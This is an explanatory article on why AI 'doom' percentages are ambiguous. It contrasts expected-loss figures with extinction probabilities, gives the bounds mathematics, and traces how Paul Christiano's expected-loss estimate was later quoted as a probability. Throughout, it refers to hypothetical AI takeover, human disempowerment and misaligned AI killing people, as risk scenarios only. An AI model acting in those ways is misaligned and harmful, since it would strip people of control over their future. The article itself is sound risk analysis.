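# Expected-loss figures read as extinction probabilities in the AI risk debate

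## Two meanings of a doom percentage

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often summarize their view of the future as a single percentage, a "doom" figure. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both say 10%. Ana means that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, while Ben means that AI will make the future 10% worse on average than it could have been. His average includes some disastrous futures and many that are merely disappointing.

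A listener cannot tell from the number alone whether it is an expected loss or a probability of extinction. Both lie between 0 and 100, people give both in answer to questions like "how bad will it be?", and neither comes with a unit. Most percentages that people hear about the future are chances, of rain or of a recession, so the listener takes Ben's for a chance as well, and assumes from the word "doom" that it is the chance of extinction. Yet Ben might put that chance at 1%, or at 9%.

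### Basic terms

Ana has given an *extinction probability*, the chance that no humans remain alive. In a real example, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (reported in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

An extinction probability is one kind of *event probability*, the chance that a stated event happens. The event can also be an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. Someone who gives takeover a 20% chance has stated an event probability but hasn't estimated deaths. *Disempowerment* means people survive but permanently lose control over their future, for instance by handing one institution after another to AI systems and being unable to take them back.

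An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved, even if people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people conserve giant pandas.

Ben's number is an *expected loss*, the average share of the future's value that is lost, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If there is a 20% chance that the future is half as good as it could have been and an 80% chance of no loss, the expected loss is 10%, even though nobody dies in either outcome. A *graded figure* is any percentage that counts partial losses in proportion to their size, and an expected loss is the main example.

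People measure a loss against a *baseline*, the future with which they compare each outcome. Ben might use the future he would expect if people had aligned AI, that is, made it pursue the goals they intended. A comfortable but stagnant world is a large loss compared with that future, but it may be no loss compared with a future without advanced AI.

A *pooled estimate* is one number, such as a mean or median, calculated from several people's estimates. The mean of Ana's 10% and Ben's 10% is 10%, which is neither a chance of extinction nor a share of value.

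### Where catastrophe begins

The term "existential catastrophe" covers much more than extinction, but it still describes a yes-or-no event, so it needs a threshold. If the threshold is half of the future's value, a future that loses 51% counts in full, while one that loses 49% does not count. An expected loss has no threshold, so those two futures contribute almost equally to it. Someone certain that the world will lose exactly 30% of its potential value because of AI would report an expected loss of 30% and a 0% probability of existential catastrophe.

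The term "existential catastrophe" can cover outcomes that few newspaper readers would call doom. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly under it, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. Commenters under *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* disagree about this. One holds that existential risk, or "x-risk", includes even moderate permanent disempowerment, while another thinks most speakers mean something graver.

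### Philosophers' definitions

Academic definitions of existential catastrophe also vary, so this ambiguity does not come from careless slang. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves sorts the definitions into four approaches.

The narrowest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. The extinction has to be premature, because humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe. It also wouldn't be a disaster if humans evolved into another species that was just as intelligent and sentient. Greaves therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This is fairly precise, but it leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild civilization and a global tyranny that never ends.

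Another approach defines an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event qualifies. A dictatorship that seems permanent may fall after thirty years, in which case it never was an existential catastrophe. The definition can also include trivial acts, such as helping a stranger across the road, if an unforeseeable chain of consequences leads from the act to permanent tyranny a century later.

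Greaves prefers to look at *expected* value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On this approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than some large fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. Greaves calls the choice of α "somewhat vague or arbitrary". It could be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

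Most writers speak of lost potential instead. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord identified a problem with this approach, using the example of a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. If potential means the best future still possible, the regime hasn't destroyed it, because humanity could still escape. If the regime counts as a permanent loss, a later escape would show that the loss wasn't permanent. They concluded that potential "isn't binary" and proposed the definition by expected value. Greaves argues that definitions based on potential, properly understood,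 are equivalent to this one.

The phrase "expected value" in these definitions can cause further confusion. It helps determine which events count as catastrophes, but the probability of such an event is still an event probability, not an average like Ben's.

Expected loss and the probability of extinction can differ even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global dictatorship and no other danger. The dictatorship kills no one. It has a 60% chance of lasting forever, which would make the future worthless, and a 40% chance of collapsing without lasting harm. The probability of extinction is then zero, but the expected loss is 6% of the future's value.

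| What the percentage measures | Figure |
|---|---|
| Extinction probability | 0% |
| Probability of existential catastrophe, judged after the fact | 6% |
| Probability of existential catastrophe, judged by expected value, threshold 50% | 10% |
| The same, threshold 90% | 0% |
| Expected loss, against a future with no dictatorship | 6% |

The 10% figure arises because the dictatorship's arrival removes more than half of the expected value, whether or not it later collapses. The two 6% figures match only because the lasting dictatorship is worth nothing. If it kept a third of the future's value, the expected loss would fall to 4%, but the after-the-fact probability would stay at 6% because losing two-thirds still exceeds the threshold of half.

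Writers on AI still have to say which sense they mean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, with biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful agency as separate aspects, and reserves "AI extinction risk" for biological extinction. By contrast, the mathematician Timothy Gowers states in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended in 2015 that writers say "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, since everyone understands it.

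### Why anyone would use an expected loss

A plain extinction probability is probably the better figure for informing the public. An expected loss is useful for other purposes, such as helping a funder decide which problems to work on.

Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.1% of the people now alive. This calculation works because extinction is a loss of definite size. "Existential catastrophe" covers losses of many sizes and excludes any below its threshold. If the threshold is a loss of half, a project that turned a likely 40% loss into a 20% loss would leave the probability of existential catastrophe unchanged and so would look useless. The expected loss would fall, however, and a funder using that measure would not have to decide how large a loss counts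 as a catastrophe.

An expected-loss figure also puts different problems on one scale. If badly aligned AI lowers the expected value of the future by 10% and another problem lowers it by 2%, then removing a tenth of the AI problem is worth as much as removing half of the other. The best-documented user of such figures is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Counting only catastrophes can lead a planner to the wrong choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarianism would make all of future civilization 5% less valuable. A planner who looks only at existential risk would pick the world government, even though its expected value is 95% of the maximum, compared with 99% without it. *Longtermist (especially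 x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes the related complaint that the standard vocabulary of catastrophe discourages this kind of analysis.

Bostrom has a possible reply, since he holds that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. The average shortfall then nearly equals the probability of existential catastrophe, and a graded figure adds little. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that the future looks like this. A permanent dictator could make society almost anything from the worst possible to the best, and if several groups divide the universe's resources, some may use their share well and others badly. On present knowledge, intermediate outcomes seem too likely to ignore, though the paper grants that this is not obvious.

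Expected losses have their own drawbacks. They require a judgment about what is valuable, so two researchers could agree on the probability of every outcome and still report different expected losses. Greaves points out that even the badness of extinction depends on contested questions, such as whether it matters that future people never come to exist. Expected losses also cannot be checked afterwards. Harford, drawing on the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, asks that a forecast name an objective measure and a deadline. An extinction probability can meet both conditions (although nobody could score it if extinction happened), but an expected loss cannot, because it averages over possible futures and only one of them will happen.

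### The term p(doom)

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability of a disastrous outcome from AI, though "doom" has never had an agreed definition. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. He was writing about end-of-the-world predictions in general, and asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned of the dangers. That December the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

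Some early users saw the problem. Around 2010 another LessWrong post, *Disambiguating Doom*, listed five things the word could mean, including the deaths of billions, human extinction, and the loss of a significant fraction of the future's potential value. Shendruk later defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds permanent disempowerment and civilizational collapse, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes doom as "in the eye of the beholder". Isaac King objected to the ambiguity in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024) and gave four readings, all of them chances that AI kills people, over different periods or under different conditions. These explanations differ on which event the number refers to, but a reader would not learn from them that it might be an average.

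A comment under King's post shows that the choice of event can cause confusion even when neither figure is an expected loss. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, although he privately thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They appear to be 85 points apart, but they agree about what will probably happen.

The claim examined here is that some researchers' doom percentages are expected losses, but other people quote, compare or pool them as if they were probabilities that everyone dies. The best evidence comes from comparing a researcher's own definition, in a post or an interview, with a later retelling of the same number. Survey questionnaires also help because their wording specifies what respondents were asked to estimate, and public tables of p(doom) figures show which numbers are listed together. Many figures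 come from passing remarks that don't define them, so it may be impossible to determine what those figures were meant to measure.

Each apparent case also needs checking, because it may be an instance of the more common mistake of reading existential catastrophe as extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, reports Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes futures with survivors. The paper misreads Ord, but it doesn't mistake an expected loss for a probability, because his figure was already the probability of an event.

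## What an expected loss says about the chance of extinction

A person's expected loss sets an upper limit on the probability they assign to extinction, provided they accept a few assumptions, but it sets almost no lower limit. Both points follow from how people calculate the figure.

List the outcomes that seem possible. Give each one a probability *p* and a share *s*, the fraction of the baseline's value that disappears if that outcome happens. The expected loss *L* is the sum of probability times share over all outcomes:

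*L* = Σ (*p* × *s*)

The probabilities must add up to 100%, and an outcome with no loss adds nothing to *L*. For now, suppose extinction means losing everything, so its share is 100%.

The meaning of "half of the future's value" is less obvious. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to improve the long-term future, defines such shares through gambles. A future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin flip between the best future and near-term extinction. The method also works with baselines other than the best future, and it helps explain why expected loss is so easy to confuse with the probability of extinction. If Ben reports an expected loss of 10%, he regards the future as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction with the baseline guaranteed otherwise. He can report that figure even if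 he thinks extinction will never happen, because extinction is only the unit he uses to measure the loss.

### Three people who say 20%

Carla, Dev and Erin all report an expected loss of 20%. Carla thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction and otherwise no loss. Dev is certain that the future will be one-fifth worse than the baseline and that nobody will die. Erin thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of an AI takeover that people survive but that loses half of the future's value.

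| | Calculation | Expected loss | Extinction probability | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 20% × 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dev | 100% × 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Erin | 5% × 1 + 30% × 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 35% |

The last column gives the probability of existential catastrophe, judged after the fact, with the threshold set at a loss of half the future's value. Erin's expected loss of 20% is four times her extinction probability but well below her probability of existential catastrophe. A listener will overestimate her worry if they take the 20% for her extinction probability, and underestimate it if they take it for her probability of existential catastrophe.

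### What follows from the number

If no outcome is better than the baseline, every term in the sum is zero or positive, and the term for extinction is the extinction probability times one. The sum can't be smaller than any of its terms, so the extinction probability is at most *L*. Someone who reports an expected loss of 20% cannot consistently think that extinction is 30% likely.

An expected loss sets no useful minimum on the chance of extinction. If a 99% loss is certain but nobody dies, the expected loss is 99% and the probability of extinction is zero.

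For existential catastrophe, the range for its probability depends on the threshold *t*, the smallest share whose loss counts as one. Let *q* be the chance of losing at least that share. Those outcomes contribute at least *q* × *t* to the expected loss *L*, so *q* is at most *L*/*t* (Markov's inequality). For a given *q*, losses are worst when every outcome at or above the threshold loses everything and every other outcome loses just under *t*. The expected loss then comes close to *q* + (1 − *q*) × *t* and cannot exceed it, so *q* is at least (*L* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). If that is negative, the minimum is zero, and if *L*/*t* is above 100%, the maximum is 100%.

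| Expected loss | Extinction probability | Chance of losing at least 50% | Chance of losing at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0–20% | 0–40% | 0–22% |
| 60% | 0–60% | 20–100% | 0–67% |

These ranges are wide because very different beliefs can produce the same average. When *L* is 20%, the chance of losing at least half is zero for Dev, but 40% for someone who sees a 40% chance of losing exactly half and no chance of any other loss. When *L* is 60%, the chance of losing at least half is 100% for someone who is certain of a 60% loss. It is just over 20% for someone who puts the chance of extinction at just over 20% and otherwise expects to lose just under half of the value.

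Extra assumptions about which futures are likely, such as Bostrom's division of futures into very good and very bad ones, can narrow the ranges. If every future loses either at most 5% or at least 95%, an expected loss of 20% implies a chance of about 16% to 21% of a very bad future. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that division, but a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a weaker version. The commenter guesses that most arrangements that could become permanent and steer civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had.

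If the commenter is right, expected losses may be close to probabilities of existential catastrophe. Neither would be any closer to the probability of extinction, because a permanent dictatorship can eliminate over 90% of the future's value and leave everyone alive.

### Where the bounds fail

The maximums don't hold if some outcomes are better than the baseline. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of a future 25% better than the baseline. The gain counts as a negative loss, so *L* is 20% − 80% × 25%, which is zero. Such gains are easy to overlook because most talk of doom concerns only losses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future, and gave the origin of life as a likely past example. Smaller gains matter too, because if the baseline is the *average* future expected under aligned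 AI, some of those futures must be better than it unless they are all equally good.

One remedy is to choose a very high baseline. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives full value to a "best feasible" future, defined so that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. This nearly rules out negative losses but makes the expected loss much larger. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the illustrative figures of an 80% chance that we avoid near-worthless futures this century and, if we do, an average value of 10% of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible one, so the expected loss is 92%. The probability of extinction in this example is at most 20%, and probably lower, because the near-worthless futures also include permanent disempowerment.

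Outcomes worse than extinction cause a different problem. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all. With enough victims, this is as bad as extinction or worse. Forethought gives a less contrived example. If aliens would otherwise have put distant resources to good use, an AI that fills the universe with worthless structures does more harm than one that only ends life on Earth.

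Outcomes worse than extinction lose more than 100% of the baseline's value, so the minimum for *q* no longer holds. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future that loses six times the baseline's value, and no other danger. Then *L* is 60%, but the chance of losing at least half is only 10%, below the table's minimum of 20%. The maximums still hold, because outcomes worse than extinction can only raise *L*.

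The ceiling on the chance of extinction also depends on extinction being a total loss, which some people doubt. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually develop a civilization if humans alone died out, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. Greaves notes that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. If human extinction would destroy only a share *e* of the baseline's value, the ceiling rises from the expected loss *L* to *L*/*e*. With *e* at 40%, an expected loss of 20% is compatible with a 50% chance that every human dies.

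A figure may also cover only one danger. Suppose Farah expects AI alignment failures to reduce the future's value by 10%, entirely through disempowerment, and gives a 15% chance to an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Her 10% alignment figure is consistent with her 15% extinction probability because the ceiling applies only to extinction caused by alignment failure. Even that ceiling can fail if the dangers overlap. If misaligned AI would kill people only in worlds where a pandemic was about to kill them anyway, it would lower the future's value only a little from the baseline.

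### How values change the figure

Erin had to decide that a takeover loses half of the future's value, because no forecast could have settled that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that disempowered humans might remain numerous and materially prosperous. A longtermist may still consider this a nearly total loss, while someone who cares mainly about people now alive may consider the loss small because many people would live comfortably.

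The gap between two such people can be large. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about 50% of living people on average. That 50% is a graded figure, twice the 25% chance of extinction. Suppose Hana and Ivan accept these guesses and both give takeover a 20% chance. Their extinction probability is then 5%, if AI takeover is the only danger.

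Hana cares about the far future and thinks a takeover with survivors would destroy 90% of the future's value. Her expected loss is 20% × (25% × 1 + 75% × 0.9), or 18.5%. Ivan counts only people now alive. He treats each death as a total loss of that person's remaining life and thinks AI rule would make a survivor's life a tenth worse. His expected loss is 20% × (50% × 1 + 50% × 0.1), or 11%.

Someone's extinction probability can be calculated from their expected loss and their chance of takeover, but only by assuming what share of the future's value a takeover with survivors would lose. The result is too sensitive to that share to be much use unless the speaker has stated it. Suppose someone reports an expected loss of 20% and a 25% chance of takeover, and sees no other danger. If a takeover with survivors loses 60% of the future's value, the extinction probability must be 12.5%. If it loses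 70%, the probability falls to about 8%, and if it loses 80%, the probability is zero. Few people could say which of those three shares they believe in.

On some moral views, a future that most people would call wonderful would still be a nearly total loss. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with nature restored and little suffering among animals. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, this future may achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than a civilization confined to one solar system.

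Defining value by gambles makes that position hard to accept. Anyone who says the utopia has less than 0.1% of the best future's value must prefer a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of the best future to a guaranteed utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that its authors' common-sense intuitions are against any such trade, though they don't treat those intuitions as decisive. A reader who shares them should put the loss well below 99.9%, but a researcher who doesn't may report a very high expected loss while expecting nobody to die.

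Under other values, a gamble with a high probability of extinction can have an expected gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. As a simplified example, suppose that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and that building it brings a 60% chance that everyone dies at once and a 40% chance that everyone lives another 200 years. Building it then gives an average of 80 more years, twice as many as without it. If only years of life count, the expected loss is −100%, meaning a gain of 100%, even though the probability of extinction is 60%.

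### Losses from several problems

People often estimate the loss from one problem at a time, and the total is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If one problem takes 20% of the future's value on average and an independent one takes 20% of whatever is left, 80% of 80%, or 64%, remains, so the combined loss is 36%. Ten such losses leave 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, whereas adding them would give an impossible loss of 200%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point when he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that there cannot be many 20% losses before no potential is left.

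Chances of survival multiply in the same way. If humanity faces ten independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of causing extinction, it has about an 11% chance of surviving them all. If each danger instead carries an expected loss of 20%, about 11% of the value remains on average, but humanity could still be certain to survive, because value can be lost without extinction.

The same multiplication can happen within a single future. Forethought offers a simple model, with no extinction in it, where a future's value is the product of several independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, so it averages one-half, but the product of five factors averages only about 3%. The expected loss is therefore about 97% compared with a perfect score, or about 93% compared with the score that only one future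 in a thousand beats.

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the problems are independent. If they tend to occur together, multiplying overstates the total loss. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%, and the future is worth 19% of the best feasible one if humanity avoids catastrophe. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average risk is therefore 20% and the average value is 10%. Multiplying an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 10% gives an expected value of 8%, but working through each world separately gives about 9.6%. The product is too low because catastrophe is much more likely in the world that had little value to lose.

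### Which way the mistake runs

Suppose again that extinction is a total loss, no outcome beats the baseline, and the figure covers every danger. The expected loss then exceeds the extinction probability by the amount that outcomes with survivors contribute, which is zero for Carla, 20 percentage points for Dev and 15 for Erin. A reader who mistakes an expected loss for an extinction probability will therefore overstate the chance that everyone dies, unless extinction is the only source of loss, as it is for Carla. The reader may also rank people wrongly. Someone who reports an expected loss of 30%, all from disempowerment, looks more worried about extinction than Carla but gives it zero probability.

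Reading an extinction probability as an expected loss makes the future look better than the speaker thinks it is, because it leaves out the losses in futures where humanity survives. This can mislead people deciding what to work on. In MacAskill's example, near-worthless futures account for 20 of the 92 points of expected loss, and futures that avoid catastrophe but fall short of the best account for the other 72. Removing the risk of near-worthless futures would gain only 2 points, because the futures that replaced them would on average be only a tenth as good as the best. Making the futures that already avoid catastrophe as good as possible would gain 72.

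When one of the assumptions fails, the first mistake can understate the chance of extinction instead of overstating it. Farah's 10% leaves out the pandemic, so a reader who took it as her estimate of the chance of extinction would understate that estimate by a third.

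## How one researcher's "10% worse in expectation" became a probability of doom

Paul Christiano has twice explained in interviews that his doom percentage is an expected loss, which he put at 10% in 2019 and at "10% or 20%" in 2021. Others have since repeated both numbers, sometimes as expected losses and sometimes as probabilities.

### "10% doominess"

In August 2019, three interviewers from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked Christiano whether reducing the risk from advanced AI was worth significant effort. Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, answered as a longtermist. According to AI Impacts' transcript, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said it depended on how much of our expected future we lose by getting alignment wrong, and on how far extra effort would reduce that loss.

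He then tried to put a number on the loss. He said it was "a lot of doom probability", and that maybe alignment by itself was "like 10% doominess". One of the interviewers, Ronny Fernandez, asked what that meant. Christiano replied that "the future is 10% worse than it would otherwise be in expectation" because of our failure to align AI. Fernandez checked that he meant a change in expected value, and Christiano said yes.

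Without Fernandez's question, readers would have seen only "doom probability" and "10% doominess", and most would have taken the 10% for the chance of a disaster. Christiano kept using the language of probability even after he defined the figure, and a moment later he called it a "risk". The people who later treated his number as a probability were partly following his wording.

He also said he had made up the 10% and that it was "kind of a random number". He was confident only that the figure was below 50%, and he thought it was above 10% if advanced AI came soon. Later in the conversation he warned that he would give completely different numbers if anyone asked him again.

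The figure also covers only one way for AI to go wrong, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. Christiano said this left out most of what people normally worry about. It would leave out, for example, a dictator who seizes power with the help of an obedient AI.

Christiano wanted the number so he could judge whether alignment research was a good use of people's time. He guessed that a really good understanding of the problem could cut the loss from 10% to 5%. Few people were working on it, so one more person could plausibly contribute a thousandth of that five-point improvement. That is 0.005% of the future's expected value, or one part in 20,000, which he called a good deal.

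Gowers could turn a lower probability of extinction into a number of lives saved, but no such number follows from Christiano's result, because the whole improvement might come from futures in which everybody survives either way and people keep more control over what happens.

His reasons for a figure as low as 10% mix probabilities with judgments about value. He listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no serious problem, though he gave odds of two to one that there was. People might cope with the problem just by trying, solve it on paper in advance, or decide not to build AI that would destroy what they value. He also thought even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad".

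Unlike the others, that last possibility lowers the expected loss without lowering the chance that people build unaligned AI. Christiano said it had little effect on his estimate, but someone who gave it more weight could report a 10% expected loss while thinking that unaligned AI was quite likely.

The expected loss also depends on what someone already knows. Two-to-one odds mean a two-thirds chance that the problem is real. If there is no loss without a real problem, an overall expected loss of 10% means an average loss of 15% in the worlds where the problem is real. Learning that the problem exists would therefore raise Christiano's figure by half, even if his other views stayed the same.

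People began comparing the 10% with other figures during the interview. Asya Bergal, another interviewer, remarked that it seemed lower than many people's numbers. Christiano agreed, saying it was lower than the figures of everyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, and higher than those of almost everyone else in the world. He added that his definition of the problem was narrower than other people's. Fernandez had just established that Christiano's 10% was not the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody pointed out that other people's figures might be.

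### "10% or 20% worse"

Christiano gave his second figure in December 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The host, Filan, defined existential risk as the risk of something limiting humanity's possibilities about as drastically as extinction would, and asked whether Christiano used roughly that definition. Christiano answered that he didn't necessarily draw a "bright line" between drastic losses and moderate ones. He said he often thought about "the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost", and guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

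Filan then asked whether the future was 10% or 20% worse if people definitely failed to align AI, or whether that was the average over success and failure. If failure had a 50% chance and would make the future 20% worse, the expected loss would be only 10%. Christiano said the figure was unconditional, so it already allowed for the chance of success. If people failed as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as "a barren earth".

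That answer limits the probability he could have given to a total failure. If a total failure destroys 95% of the future's value, an expected loss of 20% allows at most a 21% chance of one. The chance could be much lower if he thought partial failures were likely. Christiano described a typical bad future as a compromise between human goals and the goals of AI systems, and such compromises can be better or worse for people.

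His expected loss may therefore have been close to his probability of an existential catastrophe caused by misalignment. But it is a poor guide to his probability of extinction, because many of the failures he described did not begin with mass death. He expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less what was going on. He compared humanity to a rich person who gives orders to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and cannot work out whom to hold responsible. He thought there could be violent conflict if people resisted. Anyone who reads the 10–20% as a chance of extinction has to assume that nearly all of the expected loss came from futures in which everyone died.

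The change from 10% to "10% or 20%" probably doesn't mean much. In 2019 Christiano said his numbers varied more from day to day than his views did.

### Retellings that kept the expected loss

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the 2019 interview in the Alignment Newsletter, which covered new work in the field. According to Shah, Christiano estimated that "AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%". The summary still describes a loss of expected value, but it attributes that loss to AI risk in general rather than to one kind of alignment failure, and it omits Christiano's admission that he had made the number up. Shah also called 10% "a relatively optimistic number", which again encourages readers to compare it with other people's figures.

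One such figure appears in the same issue of the newsletter. AI Impacts had also interviewed Shah, who thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even if longtermists did nothing more about it. The remaining 10% or so is the probability of an event, under a condition that Christiano didn't impose. A reader skimming the issue could easily conclude that the two men agreed.

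Shah kept the unit, but readers still argued about what the number meant. Christiano had argued in the 2019 interview, and later repeated to Filan, that only a few problems can each reduce the future's value by so much. A commenter on Shah's summary could not see why this made any particular problem unlikely, since the future might really be that bleak.

Another commenter defended the argument by suggesting that some possible worlds may be fragile, with a hundred things that each cut their value by 10%, while others are robust. The robust worlds would contain thousands of times more value, so they would account for most of the expected value even if they were no more likely than the fragile ones. A critic replied that this showed which worlds held most of the expected value, but not which were likely. The critic's example was someone falling from a 90-story building, who will almost certainly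 die even though most of the expected utility lies in the few cases where a net is there.

This objection suggests how an expected loss could hide a very high probability of extinction. Suppose our world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. If it is fragile, misaligned AI will kill everyone, and even with aligned AI, other problems will leave the future worth only 1 unit. If it is robust, AI will cause no trouble and the future will be worth 99 units.

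With aligned AI, the expected value would be 50 units, the average of 1 and 99. Misaligned AI destroys 1 unit half of the time, or 0.5 units on average. The expected loss is therefore 1%, while the probability that AI kills everyone is 50%. As with the pandemic that was about to kill people anyway, the expected loss sets no upper limit on the probability of extinction, because the extinction happens in worlds that had little value to lose.

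Christiano may not have had anything so extreme in mind. Still, one commenter accepted his argument and asked for the summaries of his interviews to make clear that he was discussing "value-conditioned probabilities". Another objected that "probability" already has a meaning and should not be used for anything else. Shah added a link in the summary to a comment from this discussion.

The most accurate retelling is in a public database of existential risk estimates that Michael Aird created while working with the research group Convergence Analysis. Aird (2020) described Christiano's number as the amount by which the risk of failing to align AI "reduces the expected value of the future". In the same spreadsheet row, he specified that Christiano was using a narrow conception of alignment and quoted two of Christiano's warnings that the numbers were made up.

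Aird listed this row under "existential-risk-level estimates", next to other people's chances of catastrophe and extinction. It belonged there because he had defined the category to include reductions in the expected value of the future. He also warned that most estimates in each category measured slightly different things, but his examples were different time periods and the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe in general. A reader who looked only at that warning would assume every entry was the probability of some event.

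The database's creator later compared Christiano's estimate with probabilities. In the comments under *existential risk from ai survey results*, he compared the estimates he had collected with the answers of 44 researchers, who had been asked for the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. He listed Christiano's estimate among those that were notably lower than the survey's results and noted that it covered only one type of alignment failure, but did not mention that it was an expected loss. He did say that most of the estimates weren't directly comparable and that he would "just compare the numbers anyway".

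The comparison probably gave the right order here. If a "drastically" less valuable future is one that loses at least half of its value, someone with an expected loss of 10% can give it a probability of at most 20%, provided no outcome is better than the baseline. That is below the median answer of 30% to the survey's closest question. If "drastically" also covers smaller losses, the order is uncertain, because an expected loss of 10% allows up to a 40% chance of losing at least a quarter of the value.

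### The "Probability" column

AI Impacts, which had conducted the original interview, later published its own table in *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a wiki page written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and last modified in December 2023. The page draws heavily on Aird's database. Its row for Christiano cites the 2019 interview and correctly describes his estimate as the average harm to the future from failing to align AI, but lists the figure as 0.1 in a column headed "Probability".

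Readers can work out from the whole row that Christiano's 0.1 is not a probability, but those who look only at the names and numbers will think he gives a very bad outcome a 10% chance, especially since the introduction defines the column as "the probability that AI development causes a very bad outcome". Readers can also sort the table by probability, which groups Christiano with Shah, whose 0.1 is the probability of an event, and with Toby Ord, whose 0.1 is a probability of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI.

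The row omits the word "narrow" and Christiano's remarks about random numbers, both of which were in Aird's version. A general note above the table names him among the people who expressed great uncertainty about their estimates, and says that readers should treat these as glimpses of someone's thinking at one moment. But the note describes those people as uncertain about "their probability", when Christiano's estimate was of an expected loss.

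The table was also out of date. Its last column shows whether each figure is the person's most recent public estimate that AI Impacts knew of, and Christiano's is marked "Yes". He had already given the range of 10% to 20% on AXRP in 2021, and in April 2023 he published separate probabilities for several events, including 22% for an AI takeover. Unlike the 2019 figure, these would have fit the "Probability" column. The page is labeled an early draft that may contain errors, so it is weak evidence of what AI Impacts as an organization believed about the number.

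### "10 - 20%" in a list about extinction

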